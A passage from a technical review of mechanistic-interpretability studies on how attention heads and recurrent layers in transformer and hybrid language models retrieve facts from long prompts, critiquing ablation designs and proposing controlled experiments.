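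The Jamba results probably cannot be used to test this, because the researchers ran the model without a key-value cache, so the software had to process the whole prompt again for each new token. Unless the code limited the ablation to the newest position, removing heads "during decoding" also changed how Jamba processed the haystack from the second answer token onward. The two versions would then be almost the same experiment, and similar curves would not be evidence about the effect of model size. Without Jamba, there is only one comparison between a smaller and a larger model, which is not enough to establish a trend.

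### Masking heads in models that read images

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide further evidence on the stages in *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, a study of models that take both text and images. They looked for heads that attend from the question to the relevant sentence or picture. They could not use Wu and colleagues' copying score, because a model that answers from a picture has no text to copy, so they adapted Zhang, Yin and colleagues' question-based score. They also replaced the question with "N/A", measured the same attention again, and subtracted it from the score, to remove attention that the sentence or picture would attract whatever the question was.

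Most of their ablations used Qwen3-VL-8B, in which the top 5% of heads is 58 heads. They set the selected heads' attention weights to zero in both stages. On the image task, the model has to find a small picture inside a larger one somewhere in the haystack and choose the matching candidate. These are the results:

| Heads masked in both stages | Accuracy on the image task |
|---|---|
| None | 55.00% |
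| 58 random heads | 35.70% |
| 58 random heads from the same layers as the selected ones | 22.84% |
| The 58 selected heads | 0.00% |

The control with random heads from the same layers shows how much of the damage does not depend on which heads are chosen. Accuracy falls by 55 points with the selected heads and by 32 points with the random ones, so more than half of the loss would have occurred with other heads from those layers. Many studies use only random heads that are not matched by layer, and that control would have made the selected heads look more special than they are.

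The score of exactly zero is also suspicious, because a model that had lost only the evidence would sometimes pick the right candidate by chance. The masked models sometimes answered that the necessary context was missing, so the score may be zero partly because they did not choose a candidate.

The ablation affected other tasks too. Masking heads chosen on these synthetic tests lowered the score on questions about long documents from 48.2% to 5.7%, while masking random heads lowered it to 32.2%. On questions about slides, the score fell from 71.2% to 8.9%, compared with 52.6% for random heads. Larger ablations did obvious general damage. Increasing the share of image-task heads masked from the top 1% to the top 10% reduced accuracy on the document questions from 23.31% to 3.33% and raised the share of answers with endless repetition from 1.04% to 28.41%.

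Li and colleagues masked during both prompt processing and decoding because this hurt performance much more than masking during decoding alone. They infer that the model also retrieves information while it processes the haystack and the question. This is plausible, but the comparison is weak evidence for it.

Masking both stages removes the heads from far more computation than decode-only masking, so it would do more damage even if the heads only performed some general function at every token. The comparison also lacks a condition that masks the heads only during prefill. The results therefore show what prefill masking adds when the heads are already masked during decoding, and the grid for RecurrentGemma-2B shows how much this can differ from the effect of prefill masking alone.

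The length of the answer also matters. If a model answers the image task by immediately naming a candidate, decode-only masking may come too late to change the answer, in which case its effect would be small regardless of how the model found the picture.

The method of choosing heads also favors prefill. The question's tokens belong to the prompt, so a score based on their attention picks heads that are active before the answer begins, and these may not be the heads that copy during decoding. If Li and colleagues had chosen heads by their activity while the model wrote the answer, decode-only masking might have had a larger effect.

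In a more specific test on the same 58 heads, Li and colleagues blocked only the attention from the question and answer tokens to the evidence. The haystack's tokens could still attend normally, so their cache entries, including those for the evidence, were unchanged. Accuracy still fell from 100% to 20.62% on the text task and from 55% to zero on the image task, and damage to the haystack's cache cannot explain these losses. The model seems to need these heads to read the evidence after processing the haystack. But the block covered the question, the last prompt token and the answer all at once, so the result does not show at which of them the model reads the evidence.

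### Different heads before and after the first token

Researchers who change attention at only one stage may still choose which heads to change using measurements from the other. In *PeekKV*, Go and Park (2026) measured how well a head's activity at the end of the prompt predicts its activity during the answer. They wanted to shrink the cache by giving more memory to the heads that need it. They scored each head by its largest attention weight on any single prompt token, leaving out the attention sink and the most recent tokens, and ranked the heads by the total of these scores over the whole answer.

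The ranking at the last prompt token had an average correlation of 0.58 with this final ranking, and the correlation rose to 0.77 at the first generated token. On HumanEval, where the model writes code, the correlation at the first generated token was only 0.41. That token was usually formatting, and about five formatting tokens came before the first token with real content, where the correlation was again 0.77.

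This difference affected benchmark scores when the cache was compressed. With the cache cut to 10% of its size, Llama 3.1 8B scored 89.9% on the long-context benchmark RULER when Go and Park used the first content token to choose both heads and tokens. It scored 89.3% when they used the prompt to choose the tokens, and 78.7% when they used the prompt to choose the heads as well. On HumanEval, with 40% of the cache, the three scores were 72.0%, 66.5% and 62.2%.

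Go and Park interpret this as different heads becoming active when the model moves from prefill to decoding, but their HumanEval result suggests that the kind of token may matter more than the stage. Chat prompts typically end with formatting tokens, and heads behave differently at such tokens during decoding too. The final ranking also includes the first generated token's scores, which should raise that token's correlation slightly.

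A more basic reason to doubt that the boundary itself matters is that a standard transformer applies the same weights and attention rule to the last prompt token and the first answer token. The software processes the two tokens in different batches, but Qasim and colleagues confirmed that the model would write the same answer if the software reprocessed the whole text at every step. The only differences are the token, its position, and what comes before it. "Prefill" and "decoding" are therefore useful names for when a researcher made a change, but they don't describe well what the model was doing at the time.

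In an ablation study, a list of heads can be wrong for the stage in which a researcher uses it. If heads are chosen by their behavior while the model reads the question, and masking them during decoding has little effect, the answer may depend on other heads.

### Reading through a window, answering with full attention

In one experiment from *SWAA*, a paper on making models faster, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) changed attention only during prefill. They took models trained with full attention and limited each prompt token to a window of about 2,000 tokens, but let the answer's tokens attend to the entire prompt.

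In this setup, the needle's entries are in the cache, and every answer token can attend to them. The question's tokens and the last prompt token can attend only to nearby text. The table gives accuracy for the version of Qwen3-4B that writes out its reasoning, on LongMemEval (questions about past chats, averaging 24,000 tokens) and on a RULER test with several needles in 128,000 tokens.

| Attention during prefill | Attention during decoding | Past chats | Needles |
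|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 73.0% | 85.6% |
| Window | Window | 3.2% | 0.0% |
| Window | Full | 11.8% | 0.2% |
| Window plus the first ten tokens | Full | 38.2% | 1.0% |
| Window in every other layer | Full | 59.2% | 22.8% |
| Window in every other layer, plus the first ten tokens | Full | 65.0% | 59.2% |
| Window, after fine-tuning | Full | 57.9% | 0.4% |
| Window in every other layer, after fine-tuning | Full | 73.2% | 74.0% |

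Giving the answer's tokens full access to the prompt did not restore the model's normal score. Part of the problem was the missing attention sink, since keeping the first ten tokens accessible raised the score on past chats from 11.8% to 38.2%. Fine-tuning the model to work with the window raised that score further. Neither change helped the model much in finding the needles. Only full attention in some layers during prefill brought the model close to its normal score.

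It also mattered which layers kept full attention during prefill. Before fine-tuning and without the first ten tokens, keeping it in the odd-numbered layers gave 22.8% on the needles, compared with 1.0% for the even-numbered layers. All layers had full attention during decoding in both cases, so the difference must have come from prefill. Yu and colleagues suggest that certain layers perform retrieval and need full attention.

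RecurrentGemma-2B scored 68.8% with no attention during prefill, which is compatible with this result if the amount of prefill attention a model needs depends on its design and on the task. RecurrentGemma's recurrent layers could still mix information between tokens, and its prompts were at most 4,096 tokens long. Qwen3-4B had been trained only with full attention, and it had to find several needles in a prompt about thirty times as long.

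The window affects both how the model stores information and how it retrieves it, so Yu and colleagues' experiment does not show what the distant attention was for. Haystack tokens may need it to store information in a form that later tokens can use. The question's tokens may need it to start retrieving that information. The last prompt token may also need it to begin the answer correctly, since the window applied to that token too. Yu and colleagues argue that a model that reasons at length has more chances to look up what it missed while reading. Their results for past chats are consistent with this. With the window and the first ten tokens, the reasoning model kept about half of its normal score, while the version that answers directly kept a third, falling from 62.0% to 20.6%. The needle results don't fit this explanation, because the reasoning model failed almost completely despite its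 longer answers.

### Testing four groups of positions

A better experiment would divide the text after the needle into four groups of positions instead of two stages: the rest of the haystack, the question, the last prompt token, and the answer. The researcher would block attention to the needle from each group separately and in every combination, for 16 conditions including one with no block. An ordinary prefill ablation changes the first three groups together, and Li and colleagues' more specific block changed the last three.

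Some design details would avoid problems that arose in the earlier experiments. The needle's tokens should still attend to one another, so that their cache entries are identical in all 16 conditions. Michalak and Abreu's Omit setting did not ensure this during prefill, because it zeroed every token's attention weights on the needle. The needle should contain a random code several tokens long, and the prompt should end with the start of the answer, such as "The code is". The last prompt token then produces the first part of the code and the answer's tokens produce the rest, so the researcher can score the two parts separately. A second set of runs should block an irrelevant passage that is equally long and receives a similar amount of attention. The researcher should apply each block by token position, so that it works the same way with or without a cache.

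For a standard transformer with full attention, different routes predict different results:

| How the fact reaches the answer | What should stop retrieval |
|---|---|
| Each position reads the needle just before producing a token | Blocking the last prompt token for the first part of the code, and the answer's tokens for the rest |
| The question's tokens collect the fact, and later tokens read it from them | Blocking the question |
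| Later haystack tokens collect the fact, and the model reads it from them | Blocking the haystack after the needle |
| Direct reading and the question's copy are each enough | Blocking the question together with the positions that produce the code |

Because the question comes after the haystack, the researcher can avoid 16 full runs per prompt by processing the haystack once with its block and once without, then reusing the two caches for all the conditions. In a hybrid model, the recurrent layers could carry the fact around all of these blocks, so the researcher would also have to control the recurrent state.

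The same division works for switching off whole heads, though it then answers a different question. Switching heads off only at haystack positions tests whether the model needs them to write usable entries. Switching them off only from the question onward leaves the haystack's entries intact and tests whether the model needs the heads to read those entries.

Experiments that block attention in both phases at once are essential. Suppose the model gets the later parts of the code right 98% of the time when only the question's tokens are blocked from attending to the needle, 95% when only the answer's tokens are blocked, and 4% when both are. These results would show that the model can get the code either through the question's tokens or by reading the needle as it writes. A study that blocked attention only during prefill would find almost no effect on those parts, and so would a study that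 blocked it only during decoding. Together, those two studies might seem to show that the model does not need attention to the needle at all.

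## If retrieval fails without attention, do the other layers play no part?

If a model retrieves nothing once a researcher removes its attention, it needs attention to retrieve, but its other layers may still contribute. Hybrid models are the best models for testing this because their recurrent layers can also carry information between positions.

### The argument that only attention retrieves

Michalak and Abreu conclude that hybrid models show "complete functional segregation", with attention doing all the retrieval and the recurrent layers none. They removed every attention head in RecurrentGemma-2B, RecurrentGemma-9B and Jamba-Mini-1.6 while the models wrote their answers, and all three scored zero on the needle test.

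A score of zero is stronger evidence here than it would be under all-or-nothing scoring, because fragments such as "sunny day" get points and even a vague memory of the needle could have scored something. In the two RecurrentGemma models, attention also worked normally while the model read the prompt, so the recurrent layers reached the end of the prompt with the same running memory as in the intact model. That memory was not enough for the model to write any part of the needle.

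They also tried to help the recurrent layers by giving the models the context and question twice. On the second reading, the model has already processed the question, so a layer with limited memory could keep the relevant sentence and drop the rest. With no attention heads, the score stayed at zero. Jamba reportedly kept near-perfect retrieval with only five of the 32 heads in each attention layer, or about 15%. If so few heads are enough, and nothing can replace them, they would seem to do all of the retrieval.

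The claim that retrieval is near-perfect with five heads is doubtful, because the results section shows Jamba's retrieval staying at 100% down to 27 heads per layer, then declining and dropping to zero at six. The discussion puts the collapse at four heads instead. The code also chooses the heads while the model runs, so more than 15% of them may be used over a whole answer.

One of the printed answers suggests that the recurrent layers keep some information from the prompt. With attention removed in both stages, RecurrentGemma-2B wrote "I am a programmer" over and over. The haystack consists of essays by a programmer, and only the recurrent layers could have carried that information into the answer. The match may be a coincidence, though, and the repetition shows that the model had lost more than its ability to retrieve.

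### Two parts in series

When two components work in series, removing either one stops the process. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, found a clear example of this in Llama 3.1 8B. They studied MMLU, where each question lists four options and asks for the letter of the right one. A "gather" head collects the words of each option at the end of that option's line. In the next layer, an "aggregate" head attends from the end of the prompt to the right line and retrieves the answer.

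They cut the model down to its first 18 layers and removed every head in the last two of these except the gather and aggregate heads. Then they removed those as well:

| Heads kept in the last two layers | MMLU | Tasks that need little retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Gather and aggregate | 66.3% | 39.1% |
| Aggregate only | 24.4% | 39.2% |
| Gather only | 25.6% | 39.2% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 39.2% |

Guessing gives 25% accuracy. A researcher who removed only the gather head or only the aggregate head could conclude that retrieval depends exclusively on the head they removed. In the full model, other heads make up for part of the loss. When the full model had to look up a value in a list of 20 pairs, its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 76% without the gather head and to 62% without the aggregate head.

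In a hybrid, recurrent layers could perform one of the two steps. Bick and colleagues disabled nine attention heads at the final position in Zamba2-7B, a hybrid with mostly recurrent layers, and its MMLU score fell from 64.3% to 34.9%. Its scores on tasks that need little retrieval stayed at about 70%. They conclude that attention performs the aggregate step in hybrids. They did not alter the recurrent layers, so those layers may still do some of the gathering. The same study found that purely recurrent models learn both steps.

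Michalak and Abreu's grid of attention settings suggests that the recurrent layers contribute to retrieval. RecurrentGemma-2B could still retrieve the needle when attention was active only during decoding. To copy "sandwich" after writing "eat a", a head has to find the needle token that came after those words, so the key at "sandwich" must contain information about the preceding words. Without attention during prefill, only the recurrent layers could have put that information there. Attention therefore retrieved the needle in this condition, but it probably relied on information that the recurrent layers had added to the keys. The same may be true of the intact model, where the first two layers are recurrent and write to every token's residual stream before any attention layer computes its keys.

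*Retrievit* (Pantazopoulos, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence that recurrent layers contribute to retrieval, using small models trained from scratch. The task was to find a pair of tokens in a random sequence and reproduce the three tokens after it. Hybrids, which have recurrent layers in place of some attention layers, learned this from less data than pure transformers. Hybrids trained on sequences of up to 100 tokens also did better on longer ones. If recurrent layers contributed nothing to retrieval, replacing attention layers with them should not have helped. But transformers without position information learned about as slowly as purely recurrent models, so the recurrent layers may help mainly by keeping track of order.

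### Removing the recurrent layers

Michalak and Abreu never ablated the recurrent layers, so they cannot show that these layers contribute nothing. In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this missing test on RecurrentGemma-9B, one of the three models Michalak and Abreu studied. Their prompts repeated one token many times, with random tokens in between, and ended with that token. To test a simple form of copying, they measured how much probability the model gave to the tokens that had followed the repeated token earlier.

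They then zeroed some of the channels through which the recurrent blocks write to the residual stream, choosing those with the most influence on the right token. Zeroing 10% of the channels cut the copying signal by 96.9%, compared with 58.9% for the same number of random channels. This would be hard to explain if the recurrent layers played no part. But the large effect of zeroing random channels shows that much of the damage was general, and copying among random tokens is a different task from finding a sentence in a long text.

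A comparison in both directions can also support exclusivity. Benfeghoul, Delgado and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods*, examined transformers that had been converted into hybrids after training. Each attention layer combined ordinary attention over the last 64 tokens with linear attention, a recurrent form, for everything earlier. These are the average scores of a converted Mistral 7B on six tests of knowledge and common sense:

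| Parts left on | Average score |
|---|---|
| Both | 65.5% |
| Windowed attention only | 65.6% |
| Linear attention only | 34.8% |
| Neither | 34.4% |

Removing the linear part did not lower the model's scores, and keeping only that part was hardly better than removing both. On these tests, the model relied on windowed attention alone because of how it had been trained. The usual conversion trains the two parts together to match the original attention, so windowed attention can produce the match without the linear part. Before any fine-tuning, the linear part alone scored 47.2% when Benfeghoul and colleagues trained it to match the original output by itself, compared with 35.4% under the usual objective.

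### Is the damage specific to retrieval?

Michalak and Abreu also argue that attention in hybrids does little besides retrieval. They tested Jamba on MMLU and on GLUE, a set of short language-understanding tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Removing all attention lowered the score by about 42 points on MMLU but only 6.6 on GLUE. With five heads per layer, scores fell by about six points on MMLU and 9.1 on GLUE.

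The large loss on MMLU doesn't contradict their view, because finding the letter of the right option is itself retrieval. For the same reason, the good MMLU score with five heads may mainly show that those heads could still find the letter. The reported figures also conflict. The paper reports that the five-head version kept 84% of the model's MMLU performance. If a loss of six points leaves 84%, the intact model must have scored 37.5%, which is too low to fall by 42 points.

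The GLUE results are hard to interpret. Keeping five heads did more harm than keeping none, which should not have happened if attention had no role outside retrieval. Michalak and Abreu suggest that their method kept the wrong heads and that these passed on misleading information. Most GLUE tasks also have only two possible answers, so guessing is right about half the time, and a small drop in score may reflect a large loss of ability.

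Even a clean result of this kind would leave open the possibility that retrieval is simply fragile and fails first under any damage. To rule this out, researchers look for a double dissociation. Removing attention should impair retrieval and spare some other ability, while removing the recurrent layers should impair that other ability and spare retrieval. Michalak and Abreu have half of what this requires:

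| Removed | Needle retrieval | Short language tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Zero in three models | 6.6 points lower in Jamba |
| Recurrent layers | Not tested | Not tested |

In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) removed each type of layer in turn from two small hybrids. They did not test long-context retrieval, but their results show how hard it would be to obtain a double dissociation. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a short text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, with 1 being a perfect score.

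| Model | Removed | MMLU | HellaSwag | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Nothing | 48.9% | 51.6% | 7.6 |
| | Recurrent layers | 25.0% | 26.8% | 268,337 |
| | Attention layers | 21.4% | 34.1% | 625 |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | Nothing | 56.8% | 51.2% | 5.6 |
| | Recurrent paths | 22.4% | 26.5% | 295 |
| | Attention paths | 22.8% | 36.9% | 17.7 |

MMLU and HellaSwag questions have four options, so a score near 25% is no better than guessing. Removing either attention or the recurrent part reduced MMLU to that level. Removing the recurrent part hurt HellaSwag and perplexity more than removing attention did, but there was no task that the model could still do after one removal but not after the other. In Qwen, the type of layer removed hardly mattered for benchmark scores. Removing six random layers gave an average score of 20.6% on five benchmarks, and removing the six attention layers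 gave 21.0%.

Mean perplexity was 41,154 after removing random layers and 625 after removing the attention layers. Borobia and colleagues cautiously suggest that removing one type of layer can do less damage than removing arbitrary ones. But the random mean is high because of one of the five trials, which included the first layer and gave 204,370. The other four averaged 350, so they did less harm than removing attention.

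A model with a perplexity of 268,337 can't write a sentence, so it would fail a needle test even if its attention heads could still retrieve the needle. A milder test would reset the recurrent state once, after the haystack and before the question, and leave the attention cache alone. The recurrent layers would lose their running memory of the haystack but could still process the question and the answer. If the model still found the needle, it would not need that memory to answer. The recurrent layers might still have helped to form the needle's keys and values, so a further run should switch off their output only at the needle's tokens. Resetting the state in a task that needs no retrieval would show how much general damage the reset does.

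### What training leaves undeveloped

Removing attention from a trained hybrid shows what its recurrent layers learned to do while attention was available, but they might have learned more without it. In *Short window attention enables long-term memorization*, Cabannes, Beck and colleagues (2025) trained hybrids that alternate recurrent layers with windowed attention, varying only the width of the window. In single-needle tests with about 131,000 tokens, models with short windows found around 30% of the needles, while the model with a window of 2,048 tokens found almost none.

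Attention cannot explain most of those successes, because 12 attention layers with a window of 512 tokens can move information at most about 6,100 tokens, less than 5% of the prompt. The recurrent layers must have carried most of the retrieved needles. These models are a counterexample to the claim that recurrent layers in hybrids contribute nothing to retrieval.

Cabannes and colleagues think a wide window covers most of what a model needs during training, which leaves the recurrent layers little practice at remembering. RecurrentGemma also has a window of 2,048 tokens. Michalak and Abreu may well be right that its recurrent layers learned little about retrieval, but that would be a result of how Google trained it, not a general fact about hybrids. Recurrent layers can learn to remember when training forces them to. In *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (2026), a small hybrid lost its whole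 attention cache every 24 tokens and still beat chance on a task about earlier strings, though its performance dropped quickly as the task got harder.

The failure of the repeated prompt also doesn't show that recurrent layers lack the capacity. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) studied Mamba models, which have recurrent layers and no attention. Their prompt named a person before giving a phone book, so the model needed to remember only that person's entry. Accuracy still fell as the phone book grew.

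A Mamba layer updates its state h at each token t by

hₜ = exp(ΔₜA) hₜ₋₁ + ΔₜBₜxₜ

where xₜ is the token's vector, A and Bₜ control decay and writing, and Δₜ is a gate. A large Δₜ erases more of the old state and writes more of the new token. Yarden and colleagues changed only the gates at the ten digits of the right phone number. Increasing them brought accuracy close to 100%, and reducing them brought it close to zero. The state had enough room for the number all along, but the model did not protect it. A token's relevance to the question became easy to decode only after about ten layers and reached the gates later still, after some of the layers that matter most for storing the number. Giving a recurrent model the question in advance is therefore not always enough to make it keep the answer.

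### Keeping ten heads and retraining

In *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026), Bick, Xing and Gu used ablation to decide which attention heads a new hybrid should keep. They zeroed the heads of Llama-3.2-1B one at a time and measured how far accuracy fell when the model looked up a value in a list of pairs. They kept the 10 of 512 heads (2%) with the largest effects, replaced the others with recurrent heads, and trained the result to imitate the original model.

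They report that the new model reached 95.0% of the original's average score on five retrieval-heavy tasks, while a version with no attention heads reached 49.2%. A hybrid made from Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 96.4% with ten of 336 heads. One of the five tasks is the lookup task they used to choose the heads. Without that task, I calculate scores of about 93% for Llama, 95% for Qwen, and 66% for the Llama version without attention.

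As with HydraHead, the researchers retrained the model, so the result shows what is enough for the new model but not how the original worked. During retraining, the recurrent heads can take over work that attention heads used to do, and the remaining attention heads can take on new work.

One of their comparison models kept all the heads in layers 2, 6, 10 and 14 of Llama, which include only four of the 20 heads with the largest effects. After training, it reached 98.3%, more than the model with the ten selected heads. It had 128 heads, so the selection is still far more efficient. But if a model can do this well without most of the original's important heads, we can't tell from success after retraining which heads the original used.

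The new hybrids also provide some of the best evidence against a strict division of labour. Bick and colleagues kept 20 attention heads in the Llama hybrid and varied the size of the recurrent state:

| State size | Lookup accuracy | Retrieval-heavy tasks, share of original score | Knowledge tasks, share of original score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 99.3% | 95.8% | 101.9% |
| 16 | 95.4% | 92.1% | 99.3% |
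| 8 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 102.1% |
| 4 | 72.6% | 81.0% | 101.0% |

When the recurrent state shrinks from 64 to 8, retrieval gets worse while the knowledge tasks hardly change. They emphasize how little is lost, which matters for saving memory, but if attention did all the retrieval, a smaller recurrent state should not have affected it in this way. They also removed heads one at a time from the trained hybrid, and lookup accuracy fell below 70% for 11 of the 20 attention heads and five of the 492 recurrent heads.

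## Does the fact stay at its own tokens or pass to later ones?

Attention can carry a fact from the needle to the answer in one step or in several. Suppose a prompt says "Einstein is my friend" and then asks for the friend's name. The name could get into the answer in three ways:

- In direct reading, the position that is about to produce the answer attends to "Einstein" and copies the name from there.
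- In relay, a later token such as "friend" attends to "Einstein" during prefill and takes up the name. The answer position then copies it from that token.
- In guidance, "friend" also attends to "Einstein" but takes up only something that helps with the search, for example that the friend is the person named just before. The answer position uses this to aim its attention at "Einstein", and copies the name from there.

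These hypotheses make different predictions about what happens when a researcher cuts off attention to the name:

| Hypothesis | Later prompt tokens can't attend to the name | The answer position can't attend to the name |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reading | No effect | Retrieval fails |
| Relay | Retrieval fails | No effect |
| Guidance | Retrieval fails or gets worse | Retrieval fails |
| Direct reading and relay, each enough alone | No effect | No effect |

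If both cuts harm the answer, the later tokens may be guiding the answer position's attention, or the model may be combining half of the name from one place with half from another. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher can cut the later tokens off from the name, then force the answer position's attention weights back to their normal values. This should repair the answer if the later tokens were only guiding attention.

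Guidance still requires the later tokens to carry something that came from the name, since otherwise blocking their attention to it would have no effect. Guidance and relay therefore differ on whether the later tokens carry the name itself or only where it is and what kind of thing it is.

### Labels and commas

The idea that later tokens collect information predates most research on retrieval heads. In *Label Words are Anchors*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) studied prompts that give a few worked examples, such as a film review followed by "Sentiment: Positive", and then a new text to classify. They zeroed the attention from each label word, such as "Positive", to the text before it. Doing this in the first five layers of GPT2-XL and GPT-J changed the models' answers considerably. Doing it in the last five layers, or for randomly chosen words instead of the label words, made little difference.

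They then removed the examples and let the model attend only to a few saved internal states. These are GPT-J's average scores on four classification tasks:

| What GPT-J had in place of the examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The full examples | 56.82% |
| States of the label words and formatting words such as "Review:" | 55.59% |
| The same words as plain text | 40.83% |
| States of formatting words and random other words | 31.51% |
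| The best of 20 such random sets | 52.34% |

The saved states did much better than the same words as plain text, so they probably contained information from the reviews. But the best random set of tokens did almost as well as the label words, so much of that information must have been available at other tokens too.

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found something similar at punctuation marks. Their prompts for Pythia-2.8B described one person who loves parties and another who hates them, mentioned an invitation to a gala, and ended with "John feels very". The right next word, "excited" or "nervous", depends on John's tastes. They patched in attention values from a prompt with the tastes reversed, holding all the attention weights fixed. Patching the whole phrases about the two people's tastes reduced the model's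 preference for the right word by 75%. Patching only the words before the commas reduced it by 38%, and patching only the commas by 37%.

Because the attention weights were held fixed, the patched commas could not have changed where the model attended, so their effect had to come from the content the model read from them. This is good evidence for relay, at least when the model attends as it normally does.

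Relay also became more important with distance. When Tigges and colleagues ended the phrases with periods and added irrelevant text after each one, the ratio of the effect of patching the periods to that of patching the phrases rose from 0.29 to 1.15 with 22 extra tokens. Punctuation also mattered in real film reviews. Removing the direction that represents sentiment in the internal states lowered accuracy by 38 percentage points when they did it at every token, and by 18 points when they did it only at commas.

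In both studies, though, the later tokens carried a gist, either the category of a text or whether someone likes parties, while a needle test requires exact words. A comma's cached keys and values can hold far more than a yes or no, but these results don't show that models use that capacity to pass on a phrase like "sit in Dolores Park".

### Separating names from their context

He and colleagues tested exact copying in the base version of Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. They inserted 100 famous names, half of them one token long and half two, into five short prompts. One prompt reads "Here is a fact: Einstein is my friend", followed by a question about the friend's name. The others present the name as that of a person, an entry in a visitor register, the text on a badge, or an item in a list with "apple", "mouse" and "flute". They let the model write up to 12 tokens and sorted the answers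 by whether they gave the exact name, identified the right person in other words, gave a wrong name, gave no name, or were garbled.

In their first test of the context, they zeroed attention weights after the softmax, which they call "attention lobotomy", to stop all the other prompt tokens from attending to the name. The answer position could still attend to it as usual. The name's own entries were intact, so if the model read the name directly from them, its answers should not have changed. But almost half the answers gave the right person in the wrong words, such as "George" instead of "Orwell" or "J. R. R. Tolkien" instead of "Tolkien".

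The model was especially likely to give a wrong name or no name in the friend and list prompts. When asked which item in the list was a person's name, it once answered "Mouse" instead of "Nobel". In these two prompts, attention from the answer position to the name also dropped sharply in the late layers, while it hardly changed in the other three. When He and colleagues restored those attention weights to their normal values, almost all the answers referred to the right person again. This test distinguishes guidance from relay, and the result supports guidance.

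Word order probably explains why only these two prompts were affected, although He and colleagues do not discuss it. In "The name printed on the badge is Einstein", the words linking the name to the question come before the name, so the name's own cache entries can already contain that link. In "Einstein is my friend", the linking words come after the name, so the cache entry for "Einstein" cannot contain the link, and a later token has to make it. The San Francisco needle follows the first pattern, because "The best thing to do in San Francisco is" comes before the sandwich. A needle that stated the answer first might depend much more on the tokens after it.

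Guidance does not explain the changes in wording so easily. The model wrote "J. R. R. Tolkien" in the badge prompt even though its attention to the name had hardly changed. In the friend and list prompts, restoring the attention weights brought back the right person, but not always the exact words. The context tokens must therefore affect the answer in another way too. They may carry the literal form of the name, which would be relay, or they may influence whether the model copies a word or recalls a person. The experiment doesn't distinguish these possibilities. Adding a prompt with a random code would help, since the model couldn't express the code in other words.

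Letting the context tokens attend to the name in only two layers restored much of their contribution. He and colleagues tested layers 5–6, 12–13 and 19–20 separately, again with the friend and list prompts. Each pair substantially increased the share of exact names, and layers 5–6 worked best overall.

### Where the answer position reads the name

He and colleagues used a second method, "genie-in-a-bottle", to find out in which layers the answer position can read a name directly. It limits access to the name to a chosen window of layers and takes three runs:

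1. They run the prompt with the real name up to the start of the window and save the state at the name's position.
2. They run a control prompt with an unrelated token in place of the name and insert the saved state at that position. Within the window, the answer position can attend to it. They save the answer position's state at the end of the window.
3. They run the control prompt afresh, insert that state at the answer position at the same layer, and let the model finish.

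The context tokens could not attend to the name's position in any run, so they could not relay information from it. The model never produced the right person with windows in its first half, but often did with windows in its second half. The best 12-layer windows came close to full recovery. Success was highest around layer 20 and again near the end of the model, and lower around layer 24. Zeroing attention to the name in eight layers at a time pointed to the same two groups of layers.

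Direct reading in these layers can therefore be enough. But He and colleagues tested only one-token names, and they first excluded every case in which separating the name from its context led to a wrong or garbled answer. That left only cases where the model could do without help from the context, so the result can't show how often it needs that help.

In a variation, they let the answer position attend to the control token in the layers outside the window. Success generally rose, even though the token had nothing to do with the name and should have added interference. He and colleagues suggest that attending to the right position in early layers helps later layers find it, even when the content there is wrong. If so, some of the guidance happens within the answer position itself.

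### Do the context tokens store the name?

To test whether context tokens relay the name to the answer position, He et al. reversed the ablation. The context tokens could attend to the name as usual, but the answer position could attend only to the context tokens. Almost every answer was a wrong name or contained no name. They conclude that context tokens generally "do not store entity information themselves".

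The experiment shows only that the model did not write the name from the context tokens alone under this intervention. The name could still have been present in those tokens' states. He and colleagues did not train a probe to look for it there or patch those states into another prompt.

Zeroing also makes a relayed copy hard to detect. Suppose a head puts 95% of its attention on the name and 5% on a context token that contains a copy. After zeroing, the head still reads the copy at a weight of 5%, which may be too weak to affect the answer. Blocking would have rescaled that weight to 100%. Zeroing was a sensible way to avoid creating attention patterns that the model never has, but it tests only whether copies are enough at their normal, possibly tiny, weights, not whether the model could use them if it attended to them more. Running both versions would help distinguish a copy that is accessible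 from one that the model uses.

The scoring used by He and colleagues was also demanding, because the model had to write out a name, and a faint trace of the information would count as a failure. DeLise and Cromelin's models only had to pick a code from four candidates. A more sensitive test for He and colleagues would have been to check whether the right name was at least more probable than the other 99.

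The claim that context tokens do not store the name also appears to conflict with what He and colleagues write after the two-layer experiment, that attention "deposits information critical for entity copying" in these tokens' keys and values. The two statements can both be true if the tokens store something derived from the name, such as the position of a person's name, but not enough to reproduce it. It would be more accurate to say that the tokens do not store the name in a form that the answer position can copy by itself.

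He and colleagues report one exception. They added a short description after each name, such as "a physicist" for Einstein or "a writer" for Shakespeare, and again stopped the answer position from attending to the name. The number of correct answers rose substantially, though most answers were still wrong. It did not rise when they swapped the descriptions so that each person got a false one, and it hardly rose when they added "a human" to every name. They infer that a description can store a person's name if the description is true and closely associated with that person.

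Guessing would produce the same pattern. He et al. argue that the model cannot guess the name because "a physicist" could equally be Newton, but the model can guess correctly even when a description fits several people. Einstein is an obvious guess for a physicist, as Shakespeare is for a writer. A false description would lead to wrong guesses, and "a human" would give the model almost nothing to go on. The missing control is a prompt that says "x, a physicist" and never mentions Einstein. If the model answers "Einstein" just as often, the description did not need to store anything. Using obscure or invented names would also avoid the problem.

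The prompts were only a few dozen tokens long, so the answer position was always close to the name. Tigges and colleagues' results suggest that relay may matter more at longer distances, though they studied a different kind of information in a different model.

### More attention for function words

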